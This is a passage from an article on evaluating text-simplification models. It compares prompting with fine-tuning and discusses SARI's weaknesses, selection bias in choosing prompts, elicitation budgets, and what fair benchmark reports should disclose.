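On the medical texts, all eleven templates give T5-large a higher SARI than fine-tuning does, but its LENS with these templates never exceeds 7.55. In all 19 cases, the BERTScore from prompting is at most about half the BERTScore from fine-tuning. These outputs are mostly degraded text, and their SARI scores are too high.

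The tables therefore support the overall conclusion that fine-tuning was more reliable for these models, although they contradict the remark about a single exception. SARI alone could not have established that conclusion, because T5-large's SARI score on medical texts is higher with prompting than with fine-tuning, even though the prompted outputs are clearly worse.

### The same model in two studies

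The measured gap between prompting and fine-tuning also varies between studies. Kew and colleagues report a SARI of 42.17 on ASSET for prompted Flan-T5-large. In the eleven-template study, the same model's best prompted score is 36.31, which is 5.86 points lower, and its fine-tuned score is 37.91, which is 4.26 points lower. A reader who compared the prompted score from Kew and colleagues with the fine-tuned score from the eleven-template study could conclude that fine-tuning makes Flan-T5-large worse.

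Both teams computed SARI with the EASSE software, so the scoring is unlikely to be the main cause. Their few-shot setups differ in almost everything else:

| | Kew and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues, P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The guidance given to ASSET's writers | Use common words and keep the meaning |
| Examples | Three random pairs from the validation set | Three fixed pairs, mostly with easier words |
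| Decoding | Random sampling from the likeliest tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability | Beam search with four candidates |
| Output limit | 100 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Runs | Three random seeds, combined | One |
| Precision of the weights | 8 bits | Not stated for prompting |
| SARI of Flan-T5-large | 42.17 | 32.56 |
| Grade Level | 6.78 | 8.95 |
| BERTScore | 80.44 | 89.01 |
| LENS | 63.35 | 63.92 |

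The examples could account for much of the difference. ASSET's validation pairs come from the same writers as its test references, so they show the model the style that SARI rewards, including deletion and splitting. Decoding could matter just as much, since beam search can favor copying. Lower precision probably did not raise the score, because it usually makes a model slightly worse.

The lower Grade Level and BERTScore in the first column suggest that the model edited far more heavily there. LENS is almost the same in both columns, so the gap of nearly ten SARI points may reflect how much the model changed the text more than how well it wrote. The published scores can't separate the effect of the template from the effects of the examples and the decoding. Separating them would require running P2 with random sampling and the other prompt with beam search.

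Scores for fine-tuned models also vary between studies. Kew and colleagues compare their prompted models with MUSS, a version of BART-large fine-tuned on simplification pairs and on paraphrases collected from the web. MUSS also receives control tokens that set properties of the output. It scores 44.90 on ASSET, while the BART-large that Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned scores 37.96. Both start from the same model, so the difference of about seven points comes from training data and methods. This difference is as large as the average gap between prompting and fine-tuning for Flan-T5-base.

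MUSS, a fine-tuned model, outperforms prompted Flan-T5-large by 2.73 points on ASSET. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same prompt as Flan-T5-large, scores 47.69 and beats MUSS. GPT-3.5 Turbo also leads on medical texts, by 40.14 to 35.12, while MUSS leads by 41.24 to 37.29 on news articles from Newsela, another simplification collection. Each result compares one prompted system with one fine-tuned system, so together they don't show that either approach is better in general.

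### What human readers preferred

Automatic scores disagree so much that human evaluation is especially valuable. Cohen and colleagues showed 13 people source sentences, each with two simplifications, one from a prompted model and one from a fine-tuned model. The simplifications were unlabeled and in random order, and participants chose the better one or called them the same. Each person judged 20 pairs. They preferred the fine-tuned output in 122 of the 260 judgments, preferred the prompted output in 82, and called the two the same in 56.

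Excluding ties, the prompted output won 40.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 33.7% to 47.0%). If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 6 of every 1,000 such tests.

That calculation treats the 204 judgments without ties as independent. They may not be, because people who see the same pair tend to agree. Suppose all 13 saw the same 20 pairs, which the description leaves open. Each pair would then have about ten judgments without ties. If the correlation between judgments of one pair were 0.2, the effective number of judgments would be

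204 / (1 + 9.2 × 0.2) ≈ 72

and a split of this size would occur by chance in about one test in ten. The preference for fine-tuned text would still be the best estimate, but with much weaker support.

How Cohen and colleagues chose the prompted outputs further complicates the result. For each source sentence, they ranked the templates' outputs by SARI against the human references and broke ties by LENS. They also filtered out pairs with copied sentences or leaked prompt text, and chose at random when several good candidates remained.

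This favors the prompted model, because it gets up to eleven attempts at each sentence and the references help to pick the best one. Someone who needs a sentence simplified has no references, so they can't choose this way. The filter also hides copying, the most common failure of several models. Cohen and colleagues therefore find the preference for fine-tuning even more convincing.

But the selection could also hurt prompting, because SARI sometimes gives worse text a higher score. In the earlier example, the source was "His acuity is poor" and the reference was "His eyesight is bad". The sensible output "His eyesight is poor" scored 71.1 on single words. The broken output "His is bad" makes one of the reference's two additions and keeps and deletes exactly the right words, so it scores (0.67 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.889, or 88.9 out of 100. The full score also counts longer runs of words, which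 reduces the advantage of this mistake. Still, if one template produced the sensible sentence and another the broken one, selecting by SARI could mean that people see the broken one.

It is unclear which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on the model, since T5-large produces a lot of broken text with high SARI and Flan-T5-large produces little. Cohen and colleagues report only the total for all models, so a strong preference against prompted T5 could hide a tie, or a preference for prompting, among the Flan-T5 outputs. A test closer to ordinary use would fix one template per model in advance and show people whatever the model produced, including the copies.

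### Why the best of eleven scores is too high

In their summary tables, Cohen and colleagues pick one template by its average test score, which creates a milder version of the same problem. A test score depends partly on luck, because a different set of 359 sentences would have given a slightly different score. The template with the highest score is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates how well it would do on new sentences, an error statisticians call selection bias.

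The extreme case is easy to calculate. Suppose eleven templates are equally good, and each score differs from the true value by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The highest score then exceeds the true value, on average, by

s × ∫ x × 11 × φ(x) × Φ(x)¹⁰ dx ≈ 1.59s

Here φ is the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that one template's noise, measured in units of s, is below x. Φ(x)¹⁰ is the chance that the noise of the other ten templates is all below x, and the factor 11 appears because any of the 11 templates could have the highest score. For two templates the result would be 0.56s, and for a hundred 2.51s, so the bias grows slowly as researchers try more prompts.

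If SARI were a plain average over sentences, and sentence scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, s would be 12 / √359, or 0.63. The best of eleven equally good templates would then look about 1.0 point better than it is. An error of that size would matter, because Flan-T5-base's smallest deficit is 1.69 points.

Two things usually make the bias smaller. First, all the templates are tested on the same sentences, and a hard sentence tends to lower every template's score. If the templates' errors have a correlation of r, the bias shrinks to 1.59s × √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, it is half as large, or about 0.5 points in this example. Second, when the templates really differ in quality, luck has less influence on which one scores highest. The SARI scores of Flan-T5-base range over 11.57 points, far more than noise of this size could produce.

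The bias affects only the method whose results researchers select on test data. In the eleven-template study, the fine-tuning software kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation data, while the summary tables report the prompts that did best on the test data. This gives prompting a small advantage, although Cohen and colleagues also tried several training settings per model, and the tuning budgets for prompting and fine-tuning were not equal.

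### Choosing on validation data and comparing by sentence

The remedy is to choose the template on one set of sentences and measure it on another. ASSET has 2,000 validation sentences for this. Cohen and colleagues did not publish template scores on them, but their news sentences can serve as a rough substitute. For five of the nine models, the template with the highest SARI on the news sentences also has the highest on ASSET, counting T5-large's tie. For the other four, the template chosen on the news sentences scores lower on ASSET than the best template does, by 5.94 points (T5-base), 3.18 (ProphetNet), 2.86 (Flan-T5-base) and 0.96 (Pegasus-large).

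These losses are larger than selection bias alone would cause, because the news sentences, whose references are light edits, differ from ASSET. But the lower SARI sometimes comes with better text. For T5-base, selecting the prompt on the news sentences gives P0 instead of P9, which raises BERTScore on ASSET from 22.16 to 81.96. For Flan-T5-base, it gives P4 instead of P0, which raises BERTScore from 58.13 to 88.67 but widens the SARI deficit against fine-tuning from 1.69 to 4.55 points.

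After choosing a template, researchers should compare the two systems sentence by sentence. They subtract the fine-tuned score from the prompted score for each sentence and average the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some sentences being harder than others. Suppose both systems have a standard deviation of 12 points across sentences, and their scores have a correlation of 0.7:

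| Method | Standard deviation of the difference | 95% margin with 359 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the two scores as unrelated | √(144 + 144) = 17.0 | ±1.76 |
| Comparing by sentence | √(144 + 144 − 2 × 0.7 × 144) = 9.3 | ±0.96 |

With these made-up figures, a deficit of 1.69 points could be due to chance under the first method but not under the second, even though the outputs are the same.

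A paired bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval for the average difference between the systems' scores without assuming a bell curve. A program draws a new test set of the same size from the original sentences, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used this kind of test on IberianLLM, a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the prompted model with versions they trained further by reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They trained for SARI, with penalties for copying and excess length. On 304 Catalan sentences from iDEM, a collection with expert simplifications, the prompted model scored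 43.31. Training on the English ASSET dataset raised this to 44.50, a statistically significant gain under the bootstrap. Versions trained on Catalan and Spanish translations of ASSET scored 42.82 and 42.47, and neither differed significantly from the prompted model.

The prompt was chosen for the untrained model, by its SARI score on the same 304 sentences later used for testing. Any selection bias should therefore favor the untrained model, and the true gain from training may be a little larger than 1.19 points.

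SARI probably overstated the untrained model's performance for another reason too. The model often kept writing after its answer until it reached the length limit. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues noticed that such outputs often scored higher than the same outputs cut off at the right place, because the extra text added words that matched the reference. Early in training, almost half of the outputs were long enough to trigger the length penalty, and later at most 5% were. A reader would probably notice that improvement more than a gain of 1.19 in SARI.

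### GPT-4.1 with and without fine-tuning

Larger models give researchers the same choice. Kocbek and Stiglic (2025), in *UM_FHS at the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Their task was to turn abstracts of medical reviews into plain language, either sentence by sentence or as a whole. The main test set has only 37 abstracts. Each cell gives the prompted score first and the fine-tuned score second:

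| Model and input | SARI | BLEU | Grade Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, sentences | 43.34 / 42.83 | 13.93 / 20.85 | 7.46 / 12.29 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, whole abstracts | 43.53 / 42.82 | 14.11 / 22.94 | 7.48 / 11.93 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, whole abstracts | 37.01 / 43.61 | 14.74 / 16.00 | 9.05 / 10.63 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the two methods have nearly the same SARI score. Fine-tuning scores clearly higher on BLEU, which rewards wording shared with the reference texts, while prompting does better on Grade Level, producing text more than four grades easier. The prompts partly explain these differences. The prompted model was asked for text at about an eighth-grade level, while the shorter instructions used in fine-tuning named no grade. The fine-tuned model learned instead from published summaries, and those in the test set average grade 11.73. It imitates them well, so it suits someone who wants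 that style but not someone writing for eighth graders.

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1-nano's SARI score by 6.60 points on whole abstracts. But when simplifying single sentences, the fine-tuned nano often returned the wrong number of sentences, so Kocbek and Stiglic could not score it. The prompted nano scored only 29.47 on single sentences.

That low score seems to be due in large part to the prompt. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville et al., 2025) lists the results of all the teams, and the same model scored 33.94, 37.60, 40.42 and 41.32 with another team's prompts. The weakest of the five runs returned 43% of the abstracts unchanged. Its prompt told the model to copy every sentence exactly and then decide whether to adapt it, so the model may have stopped after copying.

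In the same sentence-level comparison, a fine-tuned BART, an older and much smaller model, has a SARI of 42.31. It beats GPT-4.1-nano by 0.99 or 12.84 points, depending on which team wrote the prompt. On the larger set of 217 abstracts, the best prompted GPT-4.1-nano scores higher than the best fine-tuned sentence-level BART, 39.57 to 38.71.

The nano output with the best score was still 27% longer than the source abstracts and had a higher Grade Level, at 14.90 compared with 13.54. The BART system, by contrast, cut the text to 41% of its length. The range of prompted scores may also be wider than reported, since Bakker and colleagues show at most five runs per team, chosen from the best.

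### Newer prompted models against older trained systems

Prompted general-purpose models have outperformed MUSS on Wikipedia sentences. In *Redefining Simplicity*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the long prompt from Kew and colleagues with three random examples. On ASSET, GPT-4o scored 49.20, Llama 3.1 70B scored 47.27, and Gemma 2 2B scored 46.20, compared with 44.90 for MUSS. All three also beat MUSS on the medical texts, by at least 3.7 points.

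GPT-4o's lead of 4.30 points on ASSET is fairly convincing, but Gemma's lead of 1.30 is smaller than the difference a change of template often makes. Qiang and colleagues tried only one prompt for this task, so their results don't show whether Gemma would stay ahead with another. In Batorski and Swoboda's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.77 with a hand-written instruction, just below MUSS, and between 45.33 and 52.26 with prompts found by five earlier search methods.

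Perstin and colleagues found that the prompt determined whether Claude Haiku 4.5 outscored PlanSimp, a system built for document simplification, at simplifying news articles. PlanSimp had a SARI score of 42.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 6.57 points lower with a plain instruction and 2.24 points lower with the constraint prompt, but 2.82 points higher with retrieved examples. Perstin and colleagues do not describe a separate validation set for choosing between the prompts.

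Their other baseline, a fine-tuned T5-large, scored only 30.0 and made the articles harder to read. Its name fits the pattern of the models that Cohen and colleagues released, which were trained on single sentences. If it is one of those, testing it on whole articles was unfair, and beating it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

Scores from different papers may not be on the same scale. Lamelas (2026), in *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification*, reports a SARI of about 59 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on ASSET, compared with 47.69 in the study by Kew and colleagues. Lamelas also reports about 55 for Gemma 2B, roughly ten points more than human rewrites usually score. Differences this large suggest that Lamelas calculated SARI differently, although prompts could also contribute. In Lamelas's experiment, the fine-tuned small models scored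 lower than their untuned versions, but the latter tended to write far more text than the source contained. A prompted score from one paper and a fine-tuned score from another should therefore not appear in the same table unless both teams used the same scoring software and settings.

### A results table that shows the whole comparison

Per-prompt reporting means publishing the score of every template, as Cohen and colleagues did in their appendix. The main results table can be shorter, but it should include the fine-tuned model's score, the score of a template chosen on other data, and the highest, average and lowest scores across templates. It should also include a measure of copying and at least one score besides SARI, so that readers can recognize unchanged or broken text.

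The table below does this for the two Flan-T5 models on ASSET, using the news sentences in place of validation data. A complete version would add a confidence interval for each difference, which requires scores for individual sentences.

| Model and method | SARI | Difference from fine-tuned | Copy rate | BERTScore | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flan-T5-base** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 37.92 | | 1% | 84.40 | 48.29 |
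| Template chosen on news sentences (P4) | 33.37 | −4.55 | 31% | 88.67 | 64.53 |
| Highest SARI (P0) | 36.23 | −1.69 | 13% | 58.13 | 41.14 |
| Average of 11 templates | 30.34 | −7.58 | 43% | 86.14 | 60.62 |
| Lowest SARI (P1) | 24.66 | −13.26 | 75% | 90.17 | 60.62 |
| **Flan-T5-large** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 37.91 | | 2% | 84.03 | 47.87 |
| Template chosen on news sentences (P4), also the highest SARI | 36.31 | −1.60 | 22% | 86.79 | 66.31 |
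| Average of 11 templates | 31.02 | −6.89 | 40% | 88.85 | 62.75 |
| Lowest SARI (P7) | 26.00 | −11.91 | 67% | 89.46 | 60.00 |

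## How much prompting effort each model is given

A high score can come from a good model or from a long search for the right prompt. Suppose someone tests Flan-T5-base on ASSET with templates drawn at random from the eleven used by Cohen and colleagues, and keeps the one with the highest SARI. The published scores determine how well this would work on average:

| Templates tried | Average of the highest SARI | Gap to the fine-tuned model |
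|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.34 | 7.58 |
| 2 | 32.61 | 5.31 |
| 3 | 33.65 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 34.72 | 3.20 |
| 11 | 36.23 | 1.69 |

Every row uses the same model, and only the prompting effort changes. Researchers call this effort to bring out what a model can do "elicitation". A comparison between models needs a rule for how much elicitation each one gets.

### Three rules for choosing prompts

A same-template rule gives every model identical wording. The score measures how well each model handles one request, which is useful to someone who wants to swap models without rewriting the prompt. A best-template rule gives each model the wording that suits it best, so the score estimates what a user could get after a thorough search for a good template. An equal-budget rule allows the same amount of template searching for each model, so the score measures how well the model performs after that much searching.

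These rules can lead to different winners, as in this made-up example:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 72 |

A wins by ten points if both models get template 1, but B wins by 72 to 70 if each gets its best template. Suppose instead that each model gets two templates drawn at random, and validation data correctly identifies the better one. A's three possible pairs have best scores of 70, 70 and 69, for an average of 69.7. B's have 60, 72 and 72, for an average of 68.0, so A is ahead again.

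The result also depends on the unit of the budget. Suppose testing a template costs $15 on A and $10 on B. Then $30 pays for two templates on A and all three on B, and B scores higher, 72 to 69.7.

The same-template rule takes little work and is easy to reproduce, and nobody can favor a model by working harder on its prompt. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks from Stanford, follows this rule. According to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), HELM's designers preferred simple, generic prompts because they wanted to encourage models that need no "model-specific incantations". The drawback is that the choice of template may determine which model scores higher. With template 3, B would beat A by four points.

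The best-template rule is closer to what a serious user does, and it suits questions about what a model could do with skilled prompting. But nobody can try every wording, so "best" means the best found so far. A developer could try a hundred prompts on its own model and one on a rival's, and still report results from the best prompt it had for each.

An equal budget prevents this, so it is the most reasonable default for comparing products or methods. The comparison is still open to dispute, because a search program may suit one model better than another and a larger budget may reverse the result.

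The choice of rule also matters for real models. Flan-T5-large has a higher SARI on ASSET than Flan-T5-base with eight of the eleven templates, but its lead is only 0.08 points when each model gets its best template and 0.06 points when each gets three random templates.

### The budgets in the eleven-template study

Comparing prompting with fine-tuning is harder, because the two methods use different kinds of effort. The table lists the main choices that Cohen and colleagues made and the method that each choice probably favors:

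| Choice | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples | 123,862 training pairs, filtered from 296,402 | Three demonstrations, in one template | Fine-tuning |
| Search | Several runs per model with different settings | Eleven handwritten templates, the same for every model | Fine-tuning |
| Selection | Validation data | Test scores | Prompting |
| Decoding | The settings used to check the models during training | The same settings, without adjustment | Fine-tuning |
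| Input wording | The prefix the model saw in training | Wording the model may never have seen | Fine-tuning |
| Choice of models | Small enough to fine-tune cheaply | The same small models | Fine-tuning |
| Human comparison | The model's only output | The output with the highest SARI for each sentence | Mostly prompting |

The difference in labeled examples is not unfair in itself, because prompting is attractive for needing so few, and a comparison that gave both methods 124,000 pairs would ignore this advantage. The difference in tuning is harder to defend. Cohen and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for individual models, and they could have used ASSET's validation sentences to vary the prompts for individual models too.

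Sharing the decoding settings looks neutral, but the 64-token limit is tighter for a prompted model that also lists hard words, as P3 requests.

Most of these choices favor fine-tuning, so its smaller leads are uncertain. A modest prompt search might well close Flan-T5-base's gap of 1.69 points. The gaps of more than nine points for BART-base and Pegasus-large would probably remain, since neither model wrote good simplifications with any template.

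### Prompts chosen with hidden labeled data

Selecting a prompt by its test score also uses labeled data that method descriptions seldom include. P0 contains no examples, but identifying it as Flan-T5-base's highest-scoring template on ASSET required 359 sentences with ten references each, or 3,590 human rewrites.

A researcher may put five examples in a prompt but choose its wording by testing many versions on a much larger labeled set. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) called this tuned few-shot learning and argued that it had made few-shot prompting look better than it was. In true few-shot learning, the researcher makes every decision using only the five examples, including the choice of prompt.

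They tested how much the difference matters on nine models, which ranged from 82 million to 175 billion parameters. The models completed facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was", with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. One selection method was cross-validation, in which the model predicts the answer to each of the five examples after seeing the other four. This method selects the prompt that gives the correct answers the highest probability.

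Prompts chosen from the five examples alone scored 5 to 7 points lower than prompts chosen with held-out data, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Perez and colleagues tried up to 40 examples on the smaller models and found no consistent improvement.

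Unequal access to held-out data can reverse a comparison. A model with a prompt chosen on held-out data often beat a larger model with a prompt chosen from five examples. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning on 32 examples, had a published average of 77.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, ahead of two earlier methods at 76.8 and 74.1. When Perez and colleagues chose two of ADAPET's settings without validation data, its average fell to about 73, below both earlier methods. This new ranking is also uncertain, because the earlier methods' published scores may have benefited from undisclosed use of validation data.

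They also found a case at OpenAI, which presented CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, as a zero-shot classifier on the ImageNet collection. The published code showed that the developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers reported that prompt tuning alone added about 5% to the accuracy. A rival model tested with an ordinary prompt would not have had this advantage.

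Company reports can be uneven in other ways. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some companies have tested several variants of a model to fit particular benchmarks, or compared a new model with outdated scores for competitors. Neither practice is specifically about prompts, but an outdated score was usually obtained with an older prompt.

### Automatic prompt search on HELM

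To give every model a fair search, a program can look for the prompts. Aali and colleagues added two programs that do this to HELM and tested six models on seven benchmarks. One program, BFRS, runs the model on training questions and keeps successful answers as possible demonstrations. It then tries 16 random sets of these demonstrations on validation questions. The other, MIPROv2, also uses a language model to write new instructions, and tries 13 combinations of instructions and demonstrations.

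Each model got the same number of trials, and neither program saw the test questions. For comparison, Aali and colleagues also ran a simple reasoning cue without any search. These are the average accuracies, with margins of error of about three points:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Reasoning cue | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
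| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

On these benchmarks, the cue to reason before answering raised the average across models from 60.5 to 66.2, and the searches then raised it only to 66.3. Many of the questions involve calculation or several steps, where reasoning cues usually help most.

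The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. On MMLU-Pro, for example, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 behind. The change is more convincing on MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations. There, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0 to 21.0 with HELM's prompt, but Claude was slightly ahead, at 35.3 to 34.7, when each model had its best prompt.

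A likely reason is that o3 Mini reasons without being told to, while the version of Claude tested does not. HELM gave both models the same prompt, but only o3 Mini had the benefit of reasoning. This is a serious weakness of the same-template rule, because models given the same prompt may still be tested under different conditions.

Giving every model the same prompt search can still produce a poor prompt. On MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy to 56.5%, from 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 68.5% with the reasoning cue. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for that benchmark. If a prompt's true accuracy is 65%, its score on 35 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 35), or about eight points, so a poor prompt can easily get the highest score.

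The most expensive search cost less than $10, so cost is a weak reason to skip it. The prompts it produces cost more to use, however, because they are longer. MIPROv2 added an average of 1,816 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the reasoning cue.

Aali and colleagues also give an example of an uneven comparison. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen3 4B rose from 65.4% with a plain prompt to 78.8% with MIPROv2, close to GPT-4o's 81.7% on HELM's public leaderboard. They use this to show how competitive a small model can appear with a better prompt. GPT-4o's score did not come from the same prompt search, so the comparison is not evidence that the two models are nearly equal.

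Automatic prompt search is riskier for simplification because it has to maximize a score, and maximizing SARI can select prompts that produce broken text, as it would for T5-large on the medical texts. Any search on simplification should at least reject prompts whose outputs have a high copy rate or a very low BERTScore, and people should read some of the outputs before accepting the selected prompt.

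### METR's guidance on elicitation

Some evaluators want to measure the most a model can do, because underestimating a dangerous ability could lead to harm. METR (2024), which tests AI systems for such abilities, published guidelines for this. Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the prompts, tools and other settings on a development set of tasks, then measure the model on a separate test set. If they have several versions of the model or its software, they use the one that performs best.

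The guidelines separate failures by how easily someone could fix them. Cut-off instructions, formatting errors and needless refusals are spurious failures, which are weak evidence about a model's ability. Evaluators should correct these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, evaluators may try to improve its understanding on the development tasks, but any such misunderstanding that remains on the test set counts as a failure. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might worsen performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

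In simplification, if a model wrote a good sentence but put a list of hard words in front of it, the failure would be spurious, and the evaluator should remove the list before scoring. T5-large's broken text cannot be repaired as easily. BART's copying is harder to classify, because the prompt might be the wrong kind or the model might be unable to simplify without training.

METR describes these recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet used in a full evaluation. In its overview of the method's costs, it estimates that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month. It also warns that the result can be too low if evaluators miss an easy fix, or too high if they excuse a real failure.

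The guidelines also deliberately favor higher scores. Evaluators may choose which runs to exclude or repeat, but not in ways that lower the total score. That makes sense for estimating danger, but it would be misleading for ranking two products, because ordinary users don't have an expert correcting failed runs.

METR's later work still separates development tasks from test tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR page with updates up to May 2026, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. For each model, METR chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and fixes spurious failures on a small development set. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. The setup may therefore differ between models, even though METR follows the same procedure for each.

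When METR (2026) revised its tasks and software in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because very old models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

### Templates developed on another model

A researcher may tune a prompt on one model and then use it for all the others. The comparison looks fair because everyone gets the same words, but the first model has had a search and the others have not. The SARI scores of the two Flan-T5 models on ASSET show how much this can matter:

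| Template | Flan-T5-base | Flan-T5-large | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, chosen on Flan-T5-base | 36.23 | 34.57 | Flan-T5-base, by 1.66 |
| P4, chosen on Flan-T5-large | 33.37 | 36.31 | Flan-T5-large, by 2.94 |

Each model scores higher than the other when both use the template chosen for it. A researcher who reported only one row would probably not notice that the ranking depends on the template, so the comparison is worth repeating with a template developed on the other model.

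The problem is sometimes less severe. Perez and colleagues found that prompts chosen by test accuracy transferred reasonably well between models of similar size. But researchers developed some of the strategies in the study by Cohen and colleagues on much larger models than the nine it tested. P1 and P2 follow the paper that introduced GPT-3, a model more than 200 times as large as the biggest of the nine, and P3 follows early work on chain-of-thought prompting.

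### Models that never learned to follow instructions

Instructions put pretrained-only models at a further disadvantage. BART learned to restore damaged text, so "Rewrite the sentence for ESL learners" tests whether it can follow an instruction as well as whether it can simplify. Fine-tuning teaches BART both how to simplify and what the prefix "Simplify:" calls for. The gap of more than nine points between its prompted and fine-tuned versions therefore can't be due only to a difference in simplification ability.

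Whether this is unfair depends on what the test is for. The failure rightly counts against BART if the goal is to find a model that works from a plain instruction. To find out what the model learned about easy language in pretraining, a tester should use a prompt closer to its training, such as a text with a gap where the simpler sentence would go.

Another solution, known as train-before-test, is to train every model on the task before testing any of them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) studies this approach with a method that trains each model on one example from a benchmark and then applies reinforcement learning on the remaining data, which is also used for the final evaluation. Before this training, the models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, were inconsistent with each other. Afterward, the rankings agreed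 much better.

More agreement suggests that some of the original differences came from familiarity with the task format. But the prepared scores measure how good a model is after training, so a user who doesn't plan to train the model still needs its score from before that training.

### Training and context for people

Comparisons between people and models raise the same issue. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute over nested grammar. In "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models.

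Lampinen noticed that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no explanation of the task. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original result may have reflected how well the people and the models each understood the test.

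Millière and Rathkopf call such obstacles auxiliary task demands, things a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is better English requires it to make an explicit judgment about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" avoids that demand and often gives better results.

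A good objection to this argument is that added help can supply the ability being tested. Examples of nested sentences might explain the task, but they might also teach the model the pattern it was supposed to know already. The training and feedback that people receive might do the same, so the objection is a reason to examine the help given to both people and models rather than to deny it to models.

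One check is to give only examples that are easier than the test items. If the model can handle deeper nesting than any example contained, it has not just copied them. Another is to replace the answers in the examples with random ones, as Min and colleagues did for classification. If the examples still help almost as much, they probably help by showing the format. In simplification, "output only the simplified sentence" describes the task, but a note that "acuity" means sharpness supplies part of the answer.

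The writers behind the human scores on ASSET had also received guidance and passed a qualification test, so comparing their SARI scores with those of a model given a one-word prompt is uneven. A fairer comparison would give the model the same guidance, as Kew and colleagues did in one of their prompts.

Recent evaluations differ in how they prepare people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. METR generally gives its human experts the same instructions and resources as the agents. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing AI experiments, paid 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

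Identical conditions are easier to describe, but they may suit one side better, just as HELM's prompt suited o3 Mini. The preparation in *TasteVal* gives a better idea of what skilled people can achieve. Taking the best of several human attempts also raises the baseline, so comparing it with a single model attempt would favor the people.

### What a fair report should disclose

Readers can judge whether the prompting effort was fair only if the report describes it. Perez and colleagues recommend listing every prompt considered and the method of choosing between them, counting validation examples as part of the data used, and stating the number of evaluations on the test set. Aali and colleagues warn that prompt optimization could encourage gaming of leaderboards unless evaluators take steps such as reporting their search budgets. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues is for tests of chemical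 and biological abilities, but most of its items apply to any task. It includes the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions.

These recommendations fit into a short form. The entries below are made up:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule for allocating prompts | Equal budget: 20 templates per model |
| Source of the templates | Ten written before testing, ten developed on Model A |
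| Labeled examples in the prompt | 3 |
| Labeled examples used for selection | 300 sentences with ten references each |
| Selection rule | Highest SARI among templates with a copy rate below 20% |
| Human time and computing cost | Five hours and $12 per model |
| Failures corrected by hand | Removed introductory phrases from all models' outputs |
| Evaluations on the test set | One per model |
| Fine-tuning | 50,000 pairs, six runs, best run chosen on validation data |

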